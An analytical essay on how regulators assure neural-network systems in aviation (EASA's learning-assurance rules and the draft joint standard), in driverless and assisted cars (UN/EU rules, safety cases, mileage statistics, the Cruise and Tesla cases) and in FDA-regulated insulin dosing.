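In the proposed rules, stability means that a model's output changes little when its input is noisy, which has little to do with whether a physical system such as a pendulum is stable. A network that always outputs u = 0 passes any test of this kind, because noise cannot change its output. Yet in the closed loop x_next = 1.2x + u, a nonzero state grows by 20% a step under that network. An applicant therefore has to add a second specification, for the behavior of the physical system, to the requirements in the first step of the W-shaped process.

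Solvers work well for this part of EASA's list, as the robustness proofs for ACAS Xu showed. Bezzecchi and colleagues name formal methods, runtime monitors and automatic test generation among the techniques being studied as acceptable means of compliance.

### A declared domain in place of a trace

A reviewer of ordinary software can trace a given line of code to the requirement that explains it. For a neural network, EASA instead asks whether the input lay inside the declared domain of conditions, whether the data covered that domain, and whether the model performed well enough across it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA, in Proposed Issue 3, calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability.

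This proxy is much weaker than the original. The faulty two-neuron controller, with its weight of 3, fails on measurements well inside its declared range. Knowing that an input was in the domain helps only if the developers tested that part of the domain, so the proxy's value depends on the data.

If a runway camera's domain listed four kinds of light, five kinds of weather, three runway surfaces and ten speed bands, it would contain 600 combinations. The 179,327 images used in the runway study would provide about 300 for each if spread evenly. A dataset of that size can include many images of night and many of snow but none of snow at night.

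Galibert and colleagues looked for tools that would measure completeness and representativeness directly. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, but no tool they tested could isolate even some of those factors. Experts had to interpret the results carefully, and methods that were useful on tables of numbers did not always work on images or speech. They advise using the declared domain to plan the data, then using the trained model's mistakes to find the gaps.

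The declared domain is more useful to an operator than to a certifier. One of the questions EASA suggests for applicants is what the system should not be used for, and a crew can act on the answer.

The concept paper's explainability objectives also cover the crew. Engineers and investigators need technical detail on how a model reached its output, which they might get from heatmaps or by extracting readable rules, as with the decision tree for the reactor policy. The crew needs relevant, timely information. For example, the small network for x² in the cruise-altitude section was sound only for inputs up to 1. At an input of 2, a full account of which neurons fired would be correct but useless to a pilot, while a warning that the input is out of range would help.

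### Policies trained in simulation

Issue 2 mentions reinforcement learning but does not fully address it. NPA 2025-07 also leaves it for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning and would require the scenarios used in training, as well as the data, to be complete and representative.

A complete set of scenarios doesn't guarantee complete training data, because the policy's actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose a policy learns to control the small system from starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1, with ten recorded states per run. Once it has learned u = −x, each state is a fifth of the previous one, so only a starting state can be more than 0.2 from zero. Such states make up 8% of the record, but the region they come from is 80% of the declared domain. Shorter runs from more starting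 points would fix this example, but developers may not notice the gap in a simulator with dozens of variables.

The simulator can also be wrong. Early simulations for the X-62A left out the aircraft's structural limits, and no selection of scenarios run in those simulations would have exposed the omission.

None of this covers a policy that keeps learning in service. Issue 2 covers only models that finish training before approval and then stay fixed under configuration control, and the essay reports no change on that point in Proposed Issue 3.

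### Residual risk and credit for safety

EASA accepts that some risk will remain after all this work. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the agency thinks nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system, so it aims to bound and manage the uncertainty. Under Issue 2, applicants who cannot fully explain a model's internal logic should add other safety measures to address the remaining risk. A runtime monitor is an obvious choice.

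At AI level 3, Proposed Issue 3 offers two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in place of a person. That system is similar to the monitors that protect the F-16 if it is ordinary software with a verified fallback, but if it needs its own neural network to imitate human judgement, the applicant has two learned systems to assure instead of one.

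Delegated oversight is also in some tension with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and EASA intends delegated oversight to meet that requirement.

Proposed Issue 3 also introduces credit for net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally looked at what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. Under the proposal, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer could have its assurance level reduced by one step if a dedicated EASA board agrees. No level can fall below a set floor, and the credit is not available for the most catastrophic failure conditions. That exclusion is separate from EASA's initial refusal of learned components at levels A and B.

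For conventional software, the number of objectives drops most between levels C and D. If the objectives for learned components follow a similar pattern, the credit will matter most to applicants at level C.

Demonstrating the benefit will be difficult. One source of evidence is shadow operation, in which a system runs on real flights while nobody acts on its output. If a function would prevent one accident per million flight hours, developers would need about three million hours without a dangerous output to show with 95% confidence that it would cause fewer accidents than it prevents. Even that would not be enough for a controller, because the pilot flies the aircraft during shadow operation and the record doesn't show the states that the policy would have reached by itself.

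### The joint standard and the FAA's objection

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* points out that EASA's texts set objectives without specifying tools or processes. Industry wants an agreed way to meet these objectives. The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee is defining one, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983.

The draft uses the same W-shaped process and concept of learning assurance. It treats one or more models, together with the code that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs, as a single component with its own requirements. Once the model has passed its tests, the existing standards for software and electronics apply. The draft includes a check at that point, because engineers who follow the software standard can confirm that each piece of code matches its description without checking whether the whole still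 behaves like the trained model.

The first version's limit to levels C and D matches EASA's restriction. The standard has missed its mid-2026 date, and EUROCAE still lists it as a draft. A committee meeting is scheduled for 7 December 2026, and publication is due by the end of that month. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried the standard would come too late for EASA's rules. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice.

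The FAA complains that the draft's requirements are more about how developers build a model than about the finished model. For example, two teams could follow the same process for the two-neuron controller, with few negative measurements in their data, and one could end up with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of 3. Their plans, data records and training logs could look equally good, so somebody would have to measure the finished networks over the whole declared range to tell them apart.

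The two regulators are closer than the complaint suggests, though it is sound as a warning. The draft requires developers to verify the trained model against its requirements, and EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed model that will fly. The FAA's list of six characteristics would mostly make those requirements more specific. If the two agencies don't resolve their differences, companies may have to certify the same network twice.

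### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. This requirement affects avionics makers only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that whoever writes aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to do so.

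In 2026, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI widened this link. The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It adds the same paragraph to seven articles of the aviation regulation, including those on aircrew and air operations. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account", but aviation keeps its own procedures for approval and enforcement.

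The Omnibus also postpones parts of the Act because the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. The Commission had proposed that the rules for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2028 at the latest, a year after the original date. EASA's timetable matters more to an aircraft manufacturer, since its duties will come through aviation rules.

That timetable is slipping as well. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had yet to publish its responses to the comments on NPA 2025-07. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is supposed to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. It had not appeared by September, and there was still no sign of it in early December. Its scope is broad, since the regulations EASA lists for possible amendment cover air taxis, pilot licensing, drone traffic, aerodromes and ground handling,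 among other areas.

### What a proof would be worth to an applicant

A company seeking European approval for the neural version of ACAS Xu could support much of its case with proofs. A solver could establish robustness in chosen regions and rule out particular kinds of unintended behaviour. Comparing the network with the original table, cell by cell, might bound its error at every input. EASA's view that nobody can verify a learning system exhaustively is right for systems that process camera images but too pessimistic for a network with five bounded numerical inputs, at least for properties that somebody can state precisely.

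EASA asks whether the declared domain suits real traffic, whether a remote pilot can respond in time, and whether the company will notice if performance declines in service. A proof about the network doesn't establish any of these, so the safety case would also need other evidence.

The solver would need vetting too. EASA proposes that a company must qualify an AI-based tool if it relies on the tool's output unchecked, but not if someone independently checks everything the tool produces. A solver that verifies neural networks isn't an AI-based tool in that sense, but the same reasoning applies when it finds no violation, because nobody can yet check that result as easily as a counterexample.

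At levels C and D, most applicants will probably find that tests and a well-kept record of limits are cheaper than proof and good enough. Proof would be most valuable at levels A and B, where testing can't reach the required confidence, but EASA's initial policy rejects applications at those levels regardless of the evidence. The caution is understandable, given that a real robot left a region that, according to its equations, it could not leave. But the policy also gives companies little commercial reason to produce evidence that might one day justify lifting the restriction.

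## Learned driving systems and vehicle approval

EASA will not yet accept learned components at assurance levels A or B, but road regulators are more permissive. Cars that rely on neural networks to recognise people and traffic already carry passengers without a driver. The main international rules for such cars base approval on tests, a written safety argument and monitoring after sale, and do not require a proof of safety. Proving safety for every street scene is infeasible for the same reason as proving it for every runway image. Because fatal crashes are so rare per mile, much of the evidence of safety has to come from monitoring.

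### Assistance and driverless operation

A driver assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises and stays responsible. A driverless system, which the rules call an automated driving system, does all the driving within its operational design domain. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems, and separate rules cover driverless vehicles.

A driver-assistance system relies on the driver as its fallback, but a driverless car has to bring itself to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls this a minimal risk condition. Under that regulation, a remote operator may tell the car to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre the car proposes while stationary, but may not drive it.

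Crash statistics measure different things for assisted cars and cars that drive themselves. If an assisted car approaches a red light without slowing and the driver brakes in time, no crash is recorded. An assisted car's crash rate therefore reflects the driver and the software together, and is poor evidence of how the software would drive alone.

### A safety case for one pedestrian

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. The top claim might be that a driverless shuttle poses no unreasonable risk in a certain district. Engineers divide that claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

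One of these claims could be that the shuttle, travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it needs 15 metres, so the claim looks sound. On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², it needs 21.7 metres, and the claim is false. The maker can restrict the shuttle to dry roads or limit it to 9.5 m/s in the wet, which reduces the stopping distance to 19.8 metres.

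This arithmetic assumes that the network recognises the pedestrian at once. If engineers run 100 independent track tests with a dummy and the shuttle stops every time, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 3% of such encounters. If pedestrians step out like this once every 100,000 miles, a 3% failure rate would still mean a collision every 3.3 million miles. The maker needs more evidence, and also a reason to believe that results from a dummy on a track will hold for a child on a street.

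Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer challenge each link separately. However, no program can check the argument the way a solver checks a property, and if nobody thought of a claim, its omission isn't visible in the argument. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment.

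### Hazards when nothing is broken

Car makers have long used ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults, such as a failed sensor. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a network missing a pedestrian against low sun or a passenger misusing the system in a way the maker could have foreseen. The EU regulation makes the same division, using "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for missed detections, fog, shadows and foreseeable misuse.

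ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers address known hazards by improving the system or restricting its use, and they search for unknown hazards until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A statistical method due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how often new kinds of hazardous situation will appear. If five kinds each occurred exactly once in a million test miles, new kinds are probably still appearing at about five per million miles. The estimate assumes that future miles resemble the test miles, and it doesn't measure how severe the new hazards will be.

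UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision. It sets out what a safety case must address, lists many hazards and mistakes for engineers to consider, and requires independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a road test or set an acceptable accident rate. Its most useful idea is probably the safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds in service. For the shuttle, one indicator would be how often pedestrians step out at close range. If the safety case assumes this happens every 100,000 miles but it happens every 20,000, the maker can discover the fivefold error before the shuttle hits anyone.

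### The UN and EU rules

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved global rules for driverless systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Because countries belong to two different agreements, there are two texts: a UN Regulation, under which countries recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

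| | UN Regulation | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft, expected to take effect in early 2027 | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| Scope | Driverless cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles | Driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or parking themselves |
| Required safety | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Overall risk no higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service |
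| Evidence | Safety management system, safety case, and an evaluation of the maker's test methods | Safety management system, tests, scenario results, and the maker's documents showing no unreasonable risk |
| After sale | Monitoring and reporting by the maker | Monitoring, and reports to approval authorities |

The UK's Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) points out that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, but how much better is left open. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single approach is presumed better. This flexibility is understandable for a rule meant for many countries, but a manufacturer that chooses its own standard may choose an easy one. Consumer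 Reports likewise calls the comparison insufficient without objective criteria.

Under both sets of rules, tests are only part of the evidence. The Japanese co-chair of the UN drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), also describes the safety case as central and finds no single performance measure.

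**Scenario testing.** The EU regulation distinguishes three classes of scenario. Here they are for the shuttle:

| Class | Meaning in the regulation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Foreseeable, non-critical situations within the design domain | A pedestrian waits at a crossing |
| Critical | Rare or unexpected conditions, or weaknesses of the system, that lead to emergency operation | A child steps out in heavy rain |
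| Failure | A component of the vehicle or driving system fails | The front camera stops working |

Testers have to set numerical values before they can run a scenario. One quantity the regulation defines is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. For the pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s, it is two seconds. Testers can shorten this time until the shuttle fails, which shows them where failure begins as well as whether the shuttle passes a given test. An automated search for failures, like the one researchers ran on ACAS X, can look for combinations of values that the testers would not have chosen.

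The audit examines the maker's safety management system, which is its organisation for finding and controlling hazards. An auditor might pick one reported near miss and ask who analysed it, whether anyone changed the safety case, and who had the power to stop the next software release. The audit is valuable because the software will change after approval and the organisation has to assess every change. But a good organisation can still train a bad network, which is the same objection the FAA raised against the draft aviation standard.

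**Reporting after sale.** According to Consumer Reports, the draft global rules call for prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The United States has required reports of certain crashes involving driverless or assisted cars since 2021, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the requirement for three years with a streamlined form. Consumer Reports wants more detail: whether the car had left its design domain, whether it had started to stop on its own, whether a remote operator was involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven. Mileage is the most important omission, because ten crashes could be a good record over a hundred million miles but a terrible one over one million.

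### Why road testing can't settle it

If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a maker needs this probability to be at most 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r.

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a death rate no higher than this, a maker would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death (ln(20), or about 3.0, divided by the 2013 rate). Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, who published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

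The 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles. If the standard is a careful driver with half the average death rate, the requirement with no deaths doubles to 550 million miles. A safe car can also easily fail the test. A car twice as safe as the average driver would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, so it has only a 22% chance of completing them without one. A car ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

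A fleet would need to record about 96 deaths to measure its death rate to within 20%. At the death rate for human driving, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

### Evidence that arrives sooner

Less severe events are much more common, so the same formula gives more manageable numbers. The rates are Kalra and Paddock's.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no event |
|---|---|---|
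| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A maker that estimates deaths from injuries assumes that the ratio between them is the same for software as for human drivers. Human drivers cause about 71 injuries for every death. Suppose a driverless car causes half as many injuries per mile as human drivers, but its rare mistakes happen at full speed, so that there is one death for every 20 injuries. It would then kill about 1.8 times as many people per mile as human drivers do. Near misses and hard braking are even more common than injuries, but they are less closely linked to deaths.

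Simulation can produce millions of dangerous encounters a day. Engineers estimate the crash rate by multiplying how often each situation occurs by the probability of a crash in it, then adding the results. If pedestrians step out once every 100,000 miles and the simulated shuttle hits one in 10,000 of them, this situation contributes one collision per billion miles. That estimate is accurate only if the frequency was measured correctly, simulated pedestrians move like real ones, and simulated cameras fail as often as real ones. If the real network fails to detect one pedestrian in 100, the rate is one collision per ten million miles. The estimate also leaves out crashes in any situation missing from the catalogue. Makers can test the simulator by repeating some track tests in it, and the EU regulation has criteria for judging results from virtual tools, but agreement with track tests is little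 evidence that the simulator is accurate for situations nobody can stage on a track.

Records from driverless fleets in service avoid these problems and are the most persuasive evidence so far. The Department for Transport cites a peer-reviewed study by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities. The study covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Differences this large are hard to explain away entirely. But human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles of average driving, so the record doesn't yet establish a lower death rate. The Department for Transport also notes that the results come from one operator and may not hold for others or for Britain.

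Such a comparison assumes that the human drivers faced similar streets, weather and traffic, and that crashes on both sides are equally likely to be recorded. It also treats all those miles as if the same software had driven them. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, each version covers eight million miles. By themselves, eight million miles without a death rule out only death rates more than 34 times the human rate. To combine miles from different versions, a maker has to argue that no update made the car worse, and it does so mostly with simulation and regression tests.

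### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

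Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most minor collisions, but here that fallback caused the harm because the car had misjudged what it had hit and where the woman was. An analyst who checked only that the car detects a collision and moves to a safe place would have counted this as a success.

In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. Its recall report estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Most of the earlier entries lack such an estimate from the company responsible. Cruise's fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver. At the estimated rates, a fleet would have a 5% to 39% chance of such a crash over that distance, so even a five-million-mile trial before launch would probably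 have missed the problem.

Cruise handled the reporting much worse than the repair. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Consumer Reports proposes a form that asks whether the car had begun a stop on its own, which would have made the dragging harder to omit. When a maker monitors its own cars, someone outside the company still needs access to the recordings.

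### Is the public part of the experiment?

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the EU regime never resolves the uncertainty about driverless cars before approval. Inspecting the software isn't enough, because some behaviour emerges only when the car interacts with an open environment, and no laboratory can reproduce all of it. Eriksson finds three changes in Regulation 2022/1426: declared domains limit where the car drives, scenario tests examine how the whole system behaves instead of how its components work, and road testing and surveillance after sale end the separation between testing and deployment. Regulators and makers keep adjusting the rules and the technology while the cars are on the road, and in Eriksson's view the public have become subjects of a laboratory that keeps being extended.

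This description is largely right, and the mileage calculation supports it. The calculation also supports the best reply. Nobody can drive 275 million failure-free miles before sale without putting the cars on public roads, so requiring certainty first would in practice ban them. If the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, a ban would also lead to deaths and injuries that they would have prevented. Consumer Reports, which does not favor light regulation, also holds that oversight must continue after deployment.

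The reply works only if the experiment starts with a small fleet. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 365,000 miles a year. If they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would cause about 0.04 deaths in that year, whereas 10,000 such cars would cause about 40. A small fleet also produces less evidence, since a year without a serious crash would rule out only serious-crash rates above about one per 122,000 miles. A regulator can let the fleet grow as its safety record grows. The EU has partly done this by restricting driverless vehicles to predefined areas, routes and parking facilities, and by limiting their numbers. In March 2026 it lifted the limit on numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

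None of this answers Eriksson's point about the people involved. A passenger accepts the risk of a driverless taxi by getting in, but the pedestrian in San Francisco had not agreed to it. Limits on fleet size reduce the risk to people like her, and published incident data would at least let them see how large it is.

### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

Tesla first sold its driver assistance system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for use in the Netherlands. RDW says that a car with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver stays responsible.

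RDW says it examined the system for more than eighteen months on its test track and on public roads. It puts most weight on how the car monitors the driver. Sensors check that drivers have their eyes on the road and their hands free to take the wheel, though they don't have to hold it. The car warns an inattentive driver and eventually locks the system for a while. RDW concludes that this strict monitoring makes the system safer than other driver assistance systems, and that correct use "makes a positive contribution to road safety". Its explanation doesn't give the mileage, the number of driver interventions or the crash rate, so an outsider can't check either conclusion.

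Even a driver who is watching the road may not have time to intervene. A car travelling at 50 km/h that normally brakes for a red light at 2.5 m/s² starts braking 39 metres before the line. If it doesn't brake, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as possible, at 8 m/s², needs 33 metres to stop. That leaves about 0.4 seconds to notice that the car has failed to slow down. A cautious driver will brake earlier, but then the system saves little effort.

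The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, opposes EU-wide approval. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that RDW's claim of a benefit holds only if the system adds something to the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires and creates no new risks. ETSC finds no public evidence on either point. It cites two US investigations of the American version, one into running red lights and one into failures to warn the driver, and adds that drivers can set the system to exceed the speed limit. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) also objects to hands-off use and to manoeuvres the system starts by itself. In June ETSC relayed a Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data.

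RDW states that the US and European software versions are not comparable. If so, the US investigations and any good results from American roads are both weaker evidence about the European version. The evidence would have to come from the European version itself, and most of that evidence is not public.

Much of the dispute is about what to compare the system with. RDW compares it with other driver assistance, while ETSC compares it with an attentive driver in a car with the compulsory safety equipment. The legal test compares it with current requirements. The system goes beyond existing rules, so it needs an exemption, and the Finnish transport agency, Traficom, explains that the applicant must show at least the level of safety those requirements provide. ETSC's comparison seems the most relevant for a pedestrian.

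EU-wide approval requires a weighted majority in a technical committee, which in practice means at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the German transport minister supported fast approval. Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). Sweden has indicated that it may vote against approval because of how the system handles speed limits.

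The committee discussed the file at two meetings without voting. San Vicente (2026), in *Tesla FSD*, reports that the next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December, then to 15 December. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, notes that the draft agenda mentions a possible formal vote for the first time. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving because regulators objected to its old name.

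EU-wide approval of Tesla's system would have effects beyond Tesla. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that the Commission would then have to propose changes to UN Regulation 171, the general rule for driver assistance, after a closed-door procedure in which outside groups have no formal say. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission confirmed in December that Tesla must make safety-related changes before it can win EU-wide approval. The software European drivers eventually get may therefore differ from the version RDW spent eighteen months testing.

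## Insulin dosing by neural network and the US medical device regulator

Like the road regulators, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on tests and monitoring instead of proof when it regulates medical devices. Its closest case to a learned controller is automated insulin dosing. In small trials, a neural network has dosed insulin about as well as the conventional algorithm it copies. The wearer operates the device, usually without engineering training, and sleeps for a third of the day.

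### Sensor, algorithm and pump

In type 1 diabetes the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An automated system, often called an artificial pancreas, partly replaces that function. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm then calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Small background doses, called basal insulin, offset the glucose that the liver releases between meals. A larger dose, called a bolus, offsets the glucose from a meal.

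Most commercial systems are hybrids that adjust basal insulin automatically but need the wearer to announce meals. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them.

Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over years and can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can cause a coma or death within hours. Commercial pumps can only lower glucose (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020, *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*). Insulin may take 90 minutes to start working and can stay in the body for more than seven hours. A controller that has given too much can't remove it, so the wearer has to drink juice or eat sugar.

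### A network that copies a dosing algorithm

The University of Virginia developed the technology behind Control-IQ, a system sold by Tandem Diabetes Care. The university's researchers also have an experimental controller that uses model predictive control. This kind of controller predicts how glucose would respond to various doses, chooses the best plan, gives the first dose and plans again at the next reading. This takes a lot of computation for an insulin pump, so the researchers trained a network to imitate the controller, much as Detailleur and colleagues did for their balancing robot.

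The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the first trial. Fifteen adults stayed at a hotel and used each controller for 20 hours while keeping roughly to their daily routines. According to Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas*, a trial registry page, the order was random and the participants knew which controller they were using. Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, a difference of 12 minutes over 20 hours. The network needed a sixth of the original's computation. The university calls the network safe, but its announcement gives no figure for low glucose, the outcome that matters most.

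A later version, AIDANET, is meant to work without users announcing meals. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a pilot with six adults at home. In a larger trial, participants went home after five supervised days, and Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* summarises the results. The target range in the table is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

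| Trial | Compared with | Time in range | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 adults, 20 hours on each controller | The original predictive controller | 86% against 87% | No figure in the university's account |
| 6 adults, 7 days on each system | Their usual care | 66.4% against 63.3% | Below 70 for 1.6% of the time, against 0.9% |
| 34 people aged 14 to 60, 12 days on the network | Their usual care | About 6 percentage points higher | 16 episodes in 82 supervised exercise sessions |

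The drop from 86% to 66% may reflect differences in participants and conditions rather than a worse network. In the pilot, the extra time below 70 amounts to about 10 minutes a day, which could easily be chance with six people. The pilot had no serious adverse events, but it covered only 42 person-days with the network. By the arithmetic used for driverless cars, that is only enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above one serious event per person every two weeks.

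The larger trial is more informative. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* is a conference abstract that appears to describe the same trial. It reports that average glucose fell from 177.9 to 163.8 mg/dL and that time below 70 mg/dL was no worse than with usual care, within the trial's margin. The abstract describes usual care as a hybrid system, while Type1Better also includes pumps without automation in usual care. If some participants had been using those pumps, part of the improvement may come from automation in general rather than from the neural network.

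The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the pilot's network, which copied the original algorithm, takes up 11 kilobytes, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version, and that 99% of its small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original's. For a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, an error of 0.0317 units changes glucose by 1.6 mg/dL. If all 12 doses in an hour were off by that much in the same direction, the change would be 19 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, about three doses a day would differ by more than 0.0317 units, and the size of those errors matters more than the 99% figure. The two algorithms never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, presumably because both stopped giving insulin.

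These trials had at most 55 participants in total, whereas *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials of automated insulin delivery in general, with 3,623 participants. More evidence on the network should come from a 40-person trial, which PlainTrial's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists with an estimated completion date of July 2026, and from a study in children described in UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years*.

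### What the FDA wants a maker to show

In 2019, at Tandem's request, the FDA created a device category for software that calculates drug doses from glucose readings and commands a connected pump. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts these controllers in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and sets conditions called special controls. Later manufacturers can use a shorter route to market (510(k)) by showing that their controller is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

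| Subject | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| Performance | Clinical data that represent the intended users and situations, plus data collection after sale if the FDA considers it necessary |
| Hazards | An analysis that traces every hazard to an adequate control, with each control validated in the final design |
| Lost connection | Evidence that safe therapy continues during and after the interruption |
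| Data outside the specified limits | An interface specification that keeps the controller operating safely |
| Investigation | A stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |
| Users | A study showing that intended users can operate the device safely, and a training plan |
| Labelling | Clinical results, including rates of severe low glucose and ketoacidosis, and any groups for whom the device is unsafe |

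The controller may work only with glucose sensors and insulin pumps that the FDA has cleared for this use or specifically judged suitable. This narrows the range of faults the maker has to consider.

These conditions apply equally to a neural network and an ordinary program. Under aviation software standards, developers trace code to requirements, whereas the FDA wants hazards traced to controls. If the hazard is an overdose caused by a sensor that reads too high, the control could be a dose limit outside the network. The FDA's analysis is therefore much easier to apply to a learned controller. However, the order repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so an applicant can't know in advance how much will be enough.

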